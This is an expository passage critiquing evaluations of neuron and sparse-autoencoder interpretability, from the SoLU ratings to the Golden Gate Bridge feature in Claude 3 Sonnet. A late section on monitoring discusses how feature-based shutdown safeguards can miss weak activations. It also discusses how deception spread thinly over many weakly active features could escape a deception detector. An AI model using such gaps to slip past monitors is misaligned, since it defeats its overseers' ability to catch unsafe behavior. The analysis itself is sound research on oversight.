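The three raters disagreed about the size of the effect. Two of them marked roughly 40% of neurons as interpretable in the ordinary models and 60% in the SoLU models. The third marked about 20% and 60%, a gain twice as large. After the team revealed which neurons came from which model, they discussed the difference and concluded that this rater had applied a stricter standard and was less willing to ignore small activations.

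Even with blinding, the measured difference can depend on how strict a rater's standard is. Here the stricter standard lowered the ordinary models' score but did not change the SoLU models' score. One likely reason is that SoLU shrinks weak activations before raters see them, so a strict rater finds fewer stray responses to object to. This shrinking may also have weakened the blinding, since an experienced rater might have recognized a SoLU neuron by its cleaner highlighting.

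### What SoLU did to the weak activations

SoLU alone made the models perform as badly as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. To recover the loss, the researchers added layer normalization after SoLU, which rescales a whole layer's activations to a standard size. The extra control model, which had the added normalization but not SoLU, scored about halfway between the ordinary model and the SoLU model, so SoLU does not account for all of the gain.

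The added layer normalization also lets the model undo much of what SoLU does. If a feature is spread evenly over four neurons that each have an input of 1, SoLU reduces each activation to about a quarter. Layer normalization can then scale all four back up, so later layers can still use the feature. The raters saw the activations from before the rescaling, where such features were nearly invisible.

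Elhage and colleagues suspected this and looked at examples from across the activation range, before and after the rescaling. One author took a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right" and sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that description. After the rescaling, far more of the weak activations came from unrelated text. The check was informal and unblinded, and it covered only one neuron, which the author had picked because it looked interpretable. It still revealed a problem that 660 blind ratings of random neurons had missed, because those ratings did not include weak activations.

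The authors later added a caveat to the paper that they had become "more pessimistic about this metric". Top examples show only whether a neuron responds to one thing when it is strongly active. The authors had hoped that such neurons would also tend to respond to one thing in general, but further experiments made them doubt this, especially for models designed to have clean strong activations. They now consider the metric a poor guide for choosing between model designs.

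If a neuron's strongest examples share a theme, that might be a fair sign in ordinary models that the neuron responds only to that theme, but this shortcut can fail once someone optimizes for it. SoLU acts directly on the contrast between strong and weak activations, so it can make the strongest examples more consistent while the neuron's unrelated responses move to weaker activations.

Later work at Anthropic cast doubt on the whole approach. Bricken and colleagues describe training models in which only one neuron in a layer could be active at a time, which makes superposition impossible. The neurons were still polysemantic. They explain why with a small example. Suppose that one of four equally likely features, A, B, C or D, determines the next word, and that the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron turns on only for A, the model predicts A perfectly but must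 otherwise guess among three options. If it turns on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two. The average losses, where lower is better, are

$$\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \ln 2 \approx 0.69$$

so training favours the neuron that responds to two things. For their own ratings, Bricken and colleagues drew examples from across the activation range.

Nanda, a co-author of the SoLU paper, has since written that the team thought it had solved superposition when "actually it was just smuggled in". *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, still describes SoLU as encouraging neurons to respond to only one concept. The ratings support that description only for strong activations.

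### What each comparison could detect

The percentages from the two studies are not comparable. BERT annotators needed a property shared by three of ten sentences, while SoLU raters needed a rule that covered 80% of the strongest activations. The average BERT pattern covered 6.8 of ten sentences, so it would have failed the SoLU test. In *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers*, a survey that covers the BERT study, Vijayakumar (2023) notes that researchers who ask people to annotate patterns have no standard framework for comparing their results.

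The two studies also used different controls. Bolukbasi and colleagues included random sentences to measure how often their annotators saw patterns in unsorted text. Elhage and colleagues had no such measurement, so their 60% figure is hard to interpret on its own. They used the ordinary models as a baseline, which is enough to cancel out a rater's general leniency when comparing two models. However, this baseline cannot reveal a flaw that only the new model has, such as features hidden in weak activations.

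The SoLU study could usefully have tested several datasets, since a rule that covers 80% of the strongest activations in one body of text may not hold in another. It could also have tested random directions, though they might well have scored lower than neurons there. Elhage and colleagues point out that no set of axes is special in a model's embeddings, because one could rotate the axes, adjust the next layer to match, and leave the output unchanged. BERT's 768 "neurons" are axes of this kind, so it is not surprising that they did no better than random directions. The SoLU activation function, however, preserves a feature concentrated in one neuron and suppresses a feature spread over many, which gives features some reason to line up with single neurons. The BERT result therefore does not show that such neurons are no more meaningful than random directions. Neither study compared a trained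 network with an untrained one, a control that later researchers adopted.

### The cost of looking beyond top examples

Both studies mostly left out cases where the supposed concept is present but the neuron stays inactive. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron might respond to only some instances of a pattern, and that their raters would have noticed this only if a missed instance happened to appear in the same snippet. The raters were therefore judging how specific the strongest activations were to a concept, and learned almost nothing about the neuron's sensitivity to it.

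Adding random inputs to the top examples only partly helps. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) cites earlier work in which some neurons' descriptions scored very highly on a mix of top and random inputs but had relatively low F1 scores, which penalize both false alarms and misses.

*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of a fuller test for image networks, which would measure the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the named concept across every image in a dataset. Paying three people to label every image would cost about $600 for one description of one neuron. Errors are also an obstacle, because the paid raters answered wrongly about 13% of the time. At that rate, if a concept appears in 10 out of 1,000 images, they would correctly mark about 9 of them and wrongly mark about 129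 others.

Their solution is to show raters mainly the images that affect the correlation most. They first use a model that matches images to text to estimate which images contain the concept. They then sample images with a probability based on this estimate and the neuron's activation, and weight the answers to correct for the uneven sampling. This needs about 30 times fewer labels than a uniform random sample for the same accuracy. A statistical method for combining several people's answers cuts the cost by roughly another factor of five, and the total cost of their study fell from about $108,000 to $720. However, they checked the sampling method with real raters on only five neurons, chosen for having clear concepts such as "lizard", so it may be less accurate for neurons that are harder to describe.

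## Anthropic's 2023 study of a one-layer model

When Anthropic's interpretability researchers moved from SoLU to sparse autoencoders, they designed their next blind rating to avoid the weakness of the previous one. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues combined all four practices by rating a random sample of features, hiding from the rater which items were features and which were neurons, using examples from the whole activation range, and publishing a browser covering every feature. They also studied a few features in detail, but kept that work separate from their claims about the typical feature.

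The model is a transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, cut down to a single layer with 512 neurons. Anthropic's researchers trained it on 100 billion tokens of text, then trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion samples of its neurons' activity. The autoencoders had between 512 and 131,072 features, and most of the analysis concerns one with 4,096. A model this small writes poorly but is easier to study. Because there are no later layers, a feature raises or lowers the score of each possible next token roughly in proportion to the feature's activation. The researchers could therefore compare the text that activates a feature with the tokens it makes more likely.

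### Four features that a program could check

The case studies cover features for Arabic script, DNA sequences, Hebrew and base64, which encodes computer files as letters and digits. Bricken and colleagues state that they cherry-picked these features to be easier to analyze. A short program can recognize each of the four contexts from the characters alone. Most features have no such simple test, and the paper gives text about fantasy games as an example.

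The program compares how probable a string $s$ would be in the context with how probable it is in the training text as a whole:

$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{context})}{P(s)}$$

For DNA, the program assumes that each letter is equally likely to be A, C, G or T. Suppose that the tokens AGT and GCC each make up one in a million tokens of ordinary text. The pair would then appear in ordinary text by chance with a probability of one in a trillion, while random DNA would produce those six letters with a probability of 1 in 4,096. The second probability is about 244 million times the first. The logarithm of that ratio is well above zero, so the program classifies the string as DNA.

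The researchers could use this test to measure specificity and sensitivity over millions of tokens without having anyone read them. They also checked that each feature had sensible effects on the model's output, that no single neuron had the same function, and that a similar feature appeared in a second model trained from a different random starting point.

| Feature | Correlation with the program's test | Correlation with its counterpart in the second model | Main reason for mismatches with the test |
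|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 | Other features cover some Arabic tokens, such as the prefix "al-" |
| DNA | 0.80 | 0.92 | The test misses sequences that contain spaces or punctuation |
| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 | The test also accepts hexadecimal strings, which have their own feature |
| Hebrew | 0.55 | 0.92 | Another feature covers the first part of characters split into two tokens |

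Agreement with the test ranged from good to rather poor, even among features picked for being easy to check. The explanations in the last column are plausible, but some have better support than others. For DNA, the researchers took random examples at several activation levels and examined those where the feature and the test disagreed. In all but two, the feature responded correctly to DNA that the test missed. For base64, they say only that they believe the test's breadth explains most of the mismatch.

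### The Arabic feature from its weakest to its strongest activations

Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic feature is active. That share is 25% when the feature is barely active and 98% when its activation is above 5, so a gallery of top examples would show almost nothing but Arabic script.

According to the program, three out of four faint responses occur on something other than Arabic script. The share that occurs on Arabic is still about 190 times the share of Arabic in ordinary text, so even a faint response carries a good deal of information. Some of the responses classed as non-Arabic are probably errors in the test, because it counts punctuation and other characters that several scripts share as non-Arabic, even in the middle of an Arabic sentence.

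The importance of weak activations depends on how the feature is used. Someone who treats any activation above zero as a sign of Arabic will be wrong about one time in five. A cutoff of 5 reduces that to one in fifty but misses Arabic tokens that activate the feature only weakly. Weak activations matter less for explaining what the model does, since they have proportionally smaller effects on its predictions. When Bricken and colleagues weighted each token by its activation, most of the total came from Arabic text. The overall share of 81% also implies that barely active tokens make up no more than about a quarter of the tokens that activate the feature. If they made up more, the overall share would be below 81% even if every other token were Arabic.

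The two features agreed closely on clear Arabic text, but the second model's feature was more specific to Arabic at low activations. This suggests that some of the first feature's responses to other text are accidents of one training run.

The researchers then subtracted the feature from the model's activity while it read Arabic text. The model's predictions of the Arabic tokens got worse, both on the strongest examples and on examples about half as strong. In another test, they gave the model a list of numbers from one to ten and held the feature at its maximum, and the text it generated matched their interpretation of the feature. Autoencoder training does not use a feature's effects on the output, so these tests are independent evidence for the label.

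Browsing the model's neurons would not have revealed the Arabic script feature. Only one of the 512 neurons had any Arabic script in its top 20 examples, and it appeared in just one of the 20. The neuron whose activity most resembled the feature's responds to a mixture of non-English languages, with Arabic as a small part.

Measurements of this quality exist for only four of the 4,096 features, or about 0.1% of the dictionary. They show in detail how good a feature can be. Larger-scale checks of features against known concepts have been slow to follow. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues wrote in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2026) that no earlier quantitative study had compared how activations for different concepts are distributed in SAEs and in the underlying models.

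### A blind rating across the activation range

Bricken and colleagues relied on human judgment to assess the typical feature, which they trusted more than any other measure they had. They first excluded 460 features that never or almost never activate. Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors and a co-author of *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, then scored a random set of features and neurons without knowing which were which.

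For each feature or neuron, the researchers divided the range from zero to its maximum activation into 11 evenly spaced intervals and drew examples from each. Weak activations were thus represented as much as strong ones over ranges of the same width, though less than if each interval had held an equal number of tokens. Jermyn looked at the examples from all the intervals and the tokens that the feature or neuron made more likely, and formed an interpretation. The rubric, which Jermyn had written with another author, Nick Turner, then assigned points as follows.

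| What the rater judged | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| How well the highlighted tokens fit it | 0–5 |
| How well the tokens made more likely fit it | 0–3 |
| If some of those do not fit, whether their effects are clearly separate in size from the effects of those that do | 0–1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

The points add up to 15, but the maximum score is 14, because the single point for separation is available only when some of the predicted tokens don't fit. Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons, giving each interval its own score in light of the interpretation of the whole feature.

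The median feature interval scored 12. The median neuron scored 0, which meant Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about it. Bricken and colleagues describe a score above 8 as quite interpretable, and call that threshold very subjective.

### How to read a score of 12

Only the five points for the highlighted tokens clearly depend on the interval. The scores for confidence, specificity and the fit of the predicted tokens apply to the interpretation as a whole, and together they can add up to nine points. A rater who was sure of a feature from its strong activations could therefore give nine points, which is above the threshold of 8, to an interval of weak activations in which no token fitted. Jermyn may well have lowered the confidence score in such cases, but the rubric does not require it.

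The median is high enough that this problem does not undermine it. If the other items contribute at most nine points, an interval with a total of 12 must have received at least three of the five points for its tokens. At least half of the feature intervals, which came from the whole activation range, reached that level.

A median gives little information about the worst cases. The median could be 12 if nearly all intervals in the dictionary scored 12, but also if almost half scored zero. It cannot be converted into a percentage of interpretable features, though it is easy to misremember as showing that nearly all of them are interpretable.

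The rubric also has no item for sensitivity, which the researchers measured only in the case studies. Jermyn judged each interpretation against the same examples that had suggested it, so a flexible interpretation could score well, unlike in the prediction tasks for image networks. The paper's automated scores, however, involved predictions on unseen text, and they were also higher for features than for neurons.

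The points for predicted tokens are a partial safeguard against misleading top examples. A random direction in this model might have coherent top examples, as random directions in BERT did, but there would be little reason to expect it to make matching tokens more likely. When a feature active on base64 strings also raises the probability of further base64 characters, the match is harder to explain as an accident of sorting examples by activation.

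### Weaker intervals fitted less well

Examples were more consistent with Jermyn's interpretation of a feature when they activated it more strongly. The Arabic feature showed the same pattern, which here appears in a random sample. Bricken and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder may have found directions at a slight angle to the correct ones.

A simple calculation shows why this would affect mainly the weak activations. Suppose that a learned direction is tilted by an angle $\theta$ towards an unrelated concept. If the intended concept is present with strength $s$ and the unrelated one with strength $t$, the activation is roughly

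$$a = s\cos\theta + t\sin\theta$$

With a tilt of 15 degrees, the activation is about $0.97s + 0.26t$, where $s$ is the strength of the intended concept and $t$ is the strength of the unrelated one. If each concept has a maximum strength of 10 and the two never occur together, the intended concept can produce activations up to 9.7 and the unrelated one up to 2.6. Activations above 2.6 then come only from the intended concept, while those below can come from either. If the activation range is divided into 11 equal intervals, only about the lowest three would contain activations from both concepts.

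This reading is charitable, and the ratings cannot confirm it, because a feature that represents two things, one more faintly than the other, would produce the same pattern. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that their features are probably not completely free of polysemanticity and that some of it may go unnoticed at low activations. In a later update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the series in which the paper appeared, the researchers report that they kept finding interpretable features without clear evidence that these were the "true features" of the model.

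### One rater and 162 features and neurons

Because Jermyn was the only rater, the study does not measure how much its scores depend on Jermyn's standard. The disagreement among the SoLU raters showed that this can matter a great deal. Jermyn was also an author with an interest in the outcome. The paper openly names Jermyn as the rater, but Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, mentions "a blinded human evaluator" without saying that the evaluator was one of the authors.

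The ratings were blind, but Jermyn could probably identify many of the neurons as neurons. Autoencoder training penalizes activity, so a typical feature responds in a narrow set of contexts, whereas many of the model's neurons respond in a mix of unrelated ones. Jermyn could form no hypothesis about at least half of the neurons. A rater who knows that the sample contains both neurons and features, and who expects features to be clearer, can guess that an item with no clear pattern is a neuron. This is an inference from the results. Blind comparisons in general become less blind as the real difference between two groups grows, because the difference helps the rater tell them apart.

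Bias of that kind would mostly affect doubtful cases. It might turn a neuron's 5 into a 3, but only extreme bias would produce medians of 0 and 12 from two similar groups. The comparison between features and neurons is therefore fairly reliable. The features' absolute score is less reliable because it depends on how generously Jermyn rated both groups. The team could have measured this generosity by secretly including features from a model with shuffled weights, which it inspected separately and found mostly meaningless beyond single tokens. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) later showed how badly automated scores can perform on a similar check.

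The number 412 makes the sample look larger than it is. It works out at about 2.5 intervals for each feature or neuron, out of a possible 11, and intervals from the same feature share an interpretation and most of the rubric's points. If $n$ is the number of scores, $m$ the number per feature and $\rho$ the correlation between two scores for the same feature, the equivalent number of independent scores is

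$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.8, the 412 scores carry about as much information as 184 independent scores, and with a correlation of 1, as much as 162. If those 162 were split evenly between features and neurons, there were 81 features. If 80% of those were found interpretable, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 70% to 87%. That is precise enough to show that most of the eligible features are interpretable, but not to rank this dictionary against one that was slightly better or worse.

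The researchers also began random sampling only after they had chosen a dictionary. They trained 90 dictionaries and refined the training method partly by manually inspecting features to see whether they seemed interpretable. This was legitimate, since they were looking for a method that works, but the ratings cover the features of only one dictionary, from a process tuned with interpretability in mind. Someone else's first attempt could easily produce less interpretable features.

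### The features and activity left out

Bricken and colleagues set aside 460 features, or 11% of the dictionary, which left 3,636 eligible for the analysis. Of the 460, 168 were dead, meaning they did not activate on any of 100 million examples. The other 292 were active on fewer than one example in a million and were unusual in other ways. Anthropic's summary refers to more than 4,000 features that represent things like legal language and nutrition statements, a total that includes the 460.

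If none of the excluded features is interpretable, a share $s$ among the eligible ones becomes

$$s_{\text{all}} = s \times \frac{3636}{4096} \approx 0.89\,s$$

for the whole dictionary. The starting percentages in the table are hypothetical, because the ratings give a median and not a share.

| Interpretable among the 3,636 eligible features | Among the 3,928 that are not dead | Among all 4,096 |
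|---|---|---|
| 70% | 65% | 62% |
| 80% | 74% | 71% |
| 90% | 83% | 80% |

Adding 460 zeros would lower the median only slightly, from the score that 50% of eligible features reach to the score that 56% reach. The contrast with neurons would also remain.

Counting the very rare features as failures seems roughly right. Bricken and colleagues report anecdotally that almost none of them were interpretable in the dictionaries they inspected, while almost all of the more active ones were. They regard the rare features as a by-product of autoencoder training rather than a property of the model, which is a good reason to leave them out of a study of the model. An evaluation of the method should still include them, because a method that fills a tenth of its dictionary with useless entries is worse than one that does not. However, someone reading the model's activity would seldom encounter them,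 since all 292 together would appear in fewer than 3 of every 10,000 examples even if each responded to different text.

Longer training also turns more of the rare features into dead ones, so a team that excludes only dead features could raise its reported percentage by training for longer. In large dictionaries with a strong penalty on activity, rare and ordinary features overlap in how often they activate, and the researchers needed further statistics to separate them.

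Other dictionaries can lose far more than 11% of their features. In a comment published with the paper, Nanda describes training an autoencoder on another one-layer model. It had no dead features, but more than half were very rare, which Nanda defined more loosely than the paper did, as active less than once in 10,000 tokens. A significant fraction of the features were interpretable. But even if 90% of the features outside the very rare group had been interpretable, those would have made up less than 45% of the whole dictionary.

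A percentage of features also counts every feature equally, however much each contributes. Large dictionaries tend to split a common word among many features, and one in the study has more than a hundred that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts. The percentage also leaves out activity that no feature captures. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the neurons' activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer provides. They advise treating that number with considerable caution, but it implies that even if all 4,096 features in the dictionary were perfectly clear, about a fifth of the layer's contribution would remain unexplained. Their largest dictionary recovered 94.5%, but it has 32 times as many features to interpret.

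## The Golden Gate Bridge feature and the rest of its activations

Eight months after the one-layer study, Anthropic's team applied the same method, sparse autoencoders, to Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized production model. They reported the results in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024). The paper's best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers held it at ten times its maximum activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. However, an outside reader concluded from a graph in the paper that most of the text activating this feature has nothing to do with the bridge.

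### Selected features and random samples

The researchers trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the model's activity halfway through its layers. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, leaving roughly 12 million live ones. One person looking at each live feature for one minute, the fastest pace of the SoLU raters, would need 200,000 hours, or about a century of full-time work. The team instead searched for features on topics of interest, such as deception, mainly by writing prompts on a topic and seeing which features became active. The features found this way are therefore not a fair sample of the dictionary.

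The paper mixes selected and random material, as follows.

| Material | How the researchers chose it |
|---|---|
| Four features studied in detail (the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions, transit infrastructure) | For their straightforward interpretations |
| Text examples printed beside each feature | From the 20 inputs that activate the feature most |
| Image examples | By hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons |
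| Further text examples, one click away | At random within evenly spaced intervals of activation |
| 100 features and 100 neurons, scored automatically | At random |
| 50 features and 50 neurons, inspected by hand | At random |

Templeton and colleagues write that the four features are not meant to be representative and serve only to show that interpretable features exist. They leave stronger claims, such as the claim that most features are interpretable, to a later part of the paper.

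That later part contains the random samples, but its main results are comparisons with neurons. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model from the same family, wrote a description of each of the 100 features and 100 neurons, then tried to predict their activations on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for the features on average. In the hand inspection, the neurons seemed significantly less interpretable and typically responded in several unrelated contexts. Both results could hold even if most features were mediocre, as long as the neurons were worse. The paper's text does not give the share of random features that were interpretable, although 100 features would have been enough for a useful estimate.

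The researchers report their impression of 50 features and 50 neurons, but the text doesn't describe any scoring rules, numerical result or blind human rating like Jermyn's. The researchers' hopes are less likely to influence the automated scores, though those scores depend on how well Opus writes descriptions and predicts activations.

The researchers also took a random sample of features from the 1-million-feature dictionary to test whether the features merely duplicated neurons. For 82% of the sampled features, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, which the researchers took as evidence that the features are distinct from neurons. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a response posted online in 2024, objects that 0.3 is remarkably high, because the best correlation in a simulation with random activity did not reach 0.02. The two readings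 are compatible, because a correlation of 0.3 is far above chance but means that the neuron accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the feature, too little to substitute for it.

### Scoring examples from 0 to 3

A short program could identify Arabic script, but no short program can identify text about brain sciences, so Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Opus to judge how well a feature's description matched the text that activated it.

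| Score | How the description relates to the text |
|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant to the whole passage, relative to ordinary internet text |
| 1 | Related to the passage but not near the highlighted words, or only vaguely related |
| 2 | Loosely related to the highlighted words, or related to the text near them |
| 3 | Cleanly identifies the highlighted words |

Opus scored about 1,000 activations for each of the four features, and the researchers checked some of its scores by hand. They then plotted how often each score occurred at each level of activation.

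Unlike Jermyn's rubric, this scale scored each example only on its own fit. But it measures only specificity. The researchers say sensitivity was harder to measure, and they offer only a basic check, in which the bridge feature responded strongly to the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

For all four features, Opus rated the strongest activations as highly consistent with the description, and the scores fell as activations weakened. The researchers list several possible reasons. The size of an activation might reflect the model's confidence that a concept is present, or the feature might respond weakly to related ideas, such as other San Francisco landmarks. The autoencoder might have separated concepts imperfectly, or features that are not quite at right angles might interfere with one another. The description might also be slightly wrong in a way that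 shows up mainly at low activations.

These explanations have different consequences for the label. If weak activations express low confidence or respond to neighbouring ideas, "Golden Gate Bridge" is a reasonable name for the feature's central meaning. If weak activations come from interference, the name is right but the measurement is noisy. If the description is wrong, the feature needs a different name. The specificity scores show that the label fits weak activations less well, but not which explanation is correct.

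*Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*, a sympathetic account by an outside reader, accepts that a feature that reliably predicts its concept and changes the model's behavior is at least "in the ballpark" of its label. That seems right for the strong activations of these four features, but it is harder to say how many of a feature's activations are strong.

### The label at a typical activation

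In the graph for the bridge feature, most activations are at the weak end, where Opus mostly gave low scores. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* concludes from this that the feature is irrelevant to the bridge at its median activation, and that the name fits only at very high levels, which make up less than 10% of the total. The critic estimated these figures by eye, so the 10% is rough.

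The critic argues that naming a feature after its top examples gives a false sense of security, and compares this to naming water after drowning. The bridge feature's activations match its name less often than those of the Arabic feature in the one-layer model, where 81% of the tokens that activated the feature were Arabic. Part of this gap may come from the methods, since one study used a program and the other a language model's judgment. Arabic script is also far more common than mentions of one bridge, so a small amount of unrelated activity lowers the Arabic feature's percentage much less.

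As with the Arabic feature's faint responses, activity that is mostly irrelevant to the label can still carry a lot of information about it. Suppose that one token in a million in ordinary text concerned the bridge, and that 10% of the tokens activating the feature did. A token that activated the feature would then be 100,000 times as likely to concern the bridge as a token picked at random, yet labeling every activation "Golden Gate Bridge" would be wrong nine times out of ten. The critic's reading is therefore a good objection to treating the label as a translation of the feature, but it does not show that the feature has little to do with the bridge.

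### How evenly spaced intervals change the picture

Readers who click through to the additional examples see text from across the activation range, including weak activations. But Templeton and colleagues divided the range into intervals of equal width, as Bricken and colleagues had done. If most activations are weak, this gives the rare strong ones far more space than their share of all activations.

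A simple model shows the size of the effect. Suppose that a feature's nonzero activations follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so that the share above any level $a$ is $e^{-a}$. Cut the range from 0 to 11 into eleven intervals of width 1. The share of activations in the lowest interval is then

$$1 - e^{-1} \approx 63\%$$

and the share in the top six intervals, which start at 5, is about $e^{-5} \approx 0.7\%$. A display with the same number of examples from every interval would nevertheless give those six intervals more than half of its space.

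One alternative is to form groups that contain equal numbers of activations, such as ten groups of 10% each. Another, which a commenter on the critic's post proposed, is to weight each activation by its strength. For a concept $C$, the weighted share that fits the label is

$$W = \frac{\sum_{x \in C} f(x)}{\sum_{x} f(x)}$$

where $f(x)$ is the feature's activation on token $x$, the top sum covers only tokens where the concept is present, and the bottom sum covers all tokens. In the exponential model, activations above a level $a$ contribute a share $(a+1)e^{-a}$ of the total strength. Above 5, this comes to about 4%.

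| Activation level | Share of evenly spaced display | Share of activations | Share of total strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 (lowest interval) | 9% | 63% | 26% |
| 1–5 (next four intervals) | 36% | 36% | 70% |
| 5–11 (top six intervals) | 55% | 0.7% | 4% |

These figures illustrate the method and show how much the layout can matter, but they are not measurements of the bridge feature, whose distribution may have a different shape. Suppose the label fits the strongest 10% of activations in this model and no others, which is roughly the critic's upper limit for the bridge feature. The label would then fit about 78% of the examples in the evenly spaced display, compared with 10% in a display of equal-count groups. Weighted by strength, the share would be 33%.

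Evenly spaced intervals help show how a feature's meaning changes with strength. A purely random sample would barely reveal this, because only about seven of 1,000 activations drawn at random from the exponential model would be above 5. Equal-count groups show what a typical activation looks like, but they include few strong ones. The top tenth would run from 2.3 to 11, and only one or two of 20 examples drawn from it would be above 5. Strength weighting comes closer to measuring how much of the feature's overall influence fits the label, if that influence grows in proportion to activation.

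The critic suggests keeping the intervals and printing beside each one the share of activations it contains. In the exponential model, the lowest three intervals would be labeled 63%, 23% and 9%. Readers could then see the whole range without mistaking a row of strong examples for a large part of the feature's activity. This takes almost no extra work, since anyone who has collected the activations can count them.

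### Whether the strong activations matter most

Templeton and colleagues anticipated the complaint about weak activations. They write that they do not expect very weak activations to be especially meaningful, and that the largest ones affect the model's behavior most. They also report that zeroing activations below a threshold can make features more specific without adding much to the autoencoder's reconstruction error.

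The first part of this reply follows from how a feature acts on the model. Templeton and colleagues estimate a feature's effect on a possible next token by its attribution,

$$\text{attribution}_i = f_i(\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{g} \cdot \mathbf{d}_i)$$

where $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the activation of feature $i$, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the feature's direction, and $\mathbf{g}$ measures how a small change in the model's activity at that point would alter the token's score. In a given context, an activation of 8 therefore has about eight times the estimated effect of an activation of 1.

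Weak activations can have a larger total effect than strong ones because there are so many more of them. In the exponential model, activations close to 1 are about 1,100 times as common as those close to 8. If effects are proportional to strength, the lowest interval alone contributes more than six times as much as the top six together. The largest activations are therefore a poor guide to a feature's overall role, even though each one usually has a larger effect than a weaker activation of the same feature.

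Comparisons between different features are even less reliable. Across two prompts the researchers analyzed in full, a feature's activation had a correlation of only 0.12 with the effect of switching it off, compared with 0.81 for attribution. One of the prompts asked for the capital of the state where the basketball player Kobe Bryant played. The features for the Los Angeles Lakers and for California were among the five with the largest effects on the answer, but ranked only 70th and 97th by activation. The researchers call this example somewhat cherry-picked. It shows that ignoring less active features would miss important steps in the model's computation. It does not show that activations at the weak end of a feature's range have large effects, because a feature ranked 70th may also be near its own maximum.

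The steering experiments also provide little evidence about what a typical activation does. Holding the bridge feature at ten times its maximum had an effect in conversations where the feature was normally inactive, which is good evidence that its direction has something to do with the bridge. But the feature never reaches that level without intervention. The researchers say that interesting results typically required values outside the range observed in the training data, perhaps because they changed one feature at a time while related features would normally be active together.

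### Weak activations and monitoring

Specificity at low activations matters more for monitoring a model than for steering it. One feature in the paper responds to errors in computer code, including misspelled variables, division by zero and invalid inputs. The critic imagines a safeguard that shuts down an AI when this feature is active too often. According to the critic, the feature also responds to many things that are not errors, so the safeguard would raise too many false alarms. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss some real errors.

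The trade-off is more serious if weak activations include genuine cases. If every activation above some level were relevant and every one below it were noise, a threshold would remove the noise without losing any relevant examples. A commenter on a separate critique, *EIS XIII* (Casper, 2024), looked for such a boundary in a feature for the danger of advanced AI and did not find a clear one. Some of the feature's weakest examples were highly relevant, including a line about machines programmed to destroy all technology except their own. The commenter acknowledged choosing that example, and one example can't show how common such cases are, but even a few would rule out a perfectly clean threshold.

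The researchers' observation about reconstruction error does not fully answer this concern. Reconstruction error is averaged over a large amount of text, and dangerous behavior is rare, so removing a few weak but important signals of it would hardly change the average. The result supports using thresholds to simplify explanations of ordinary text more than using them as a safety measure.

The commenter who proposed weighting by strength also suggested that several features, each responding weakly when a model is being deceptive, might together produce the deception without any feature labelled "deception" being strongly active. As evidence against this, the commenter noted that when the researchers suppressed the code error feature, the model predicted the output of faulty code as if the error were absent. The researchers held the feature at minus five times its maximum, which goes further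 than switching it off. The experiment shows that the feature can strongly affect how the model treats errors, but not that it contains all the model's information about them.

In reply, the critic suggested hiding all activations below about half of a feature's maximum, so that a display would show only what the language model was strongly representing. In the exponential model, this would keep about 0.4% of the activations and 3% of their total strength. The remaining labels would be trustworthy, but there might be very few of them on a given text. The critic had asked about this, proposing that Anthropic measure how often any feature exceeds a given fraction of its maximum.

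### The charge of cherry-picked proofs of concept

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, objected to the study's broader strategy. Before its release, Casper had published predictions about ten things Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders might achieve. In *EIS XIII*, Casper judged that the paper had achieved three of them, including a proof of concept for a useful task, but had not shown that the method could compete with other ways of removing a harmful behavior. Casper praised the experiments but said the work continued a pattern of "illustrative examples, streetlight demos, and cherry-picked proofs of concept".

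Casper also wrote that the paper had underperformed expectations, scoring −0.74 against the forecasts. The score adds $1-p$ for each achievement to which Casper had given probability $p$ and subtracts $p$ for each failure, so it equals the number of achievements minus the number Casper expected. The paper had three achievements, and Casper had expected 3.74. The shortfall was less than one item out of ten, so the criticism depends much more on which tasks the paper left out than on the score.

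The word "streetlight" refers to searching where it is easiest to look. When a commenter asked whether steering the model was not already a practical task, Casper replied that a fair test would be to choose a set of changes in advance and then use the features to make them. The researchers had instead started with features they had found and showed what those could do. Casper also wanted a comparison with established methods for changing a model's behavior, but he conceded that a fair comparison would be difficult because sparse autoencoders need so much computation before anyone can use them.

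The paper's appendix compares steering with features to a simpler method, but the selection of cases favours the features. Templeton and colleagues chose seven cases in which steering with a feature had already succeeded, so the simpler method could at best match it. For each case, they built a simpler steering direction by subtracting the model's average activity on a few examples without the relevant concept from its average activity on a few examples with it. The simpler method worked about as well in two cases and did not usefully steer the model in the other five. The researchers describe the comparison as qualitative and say that other methods might do as well or better with more examples.

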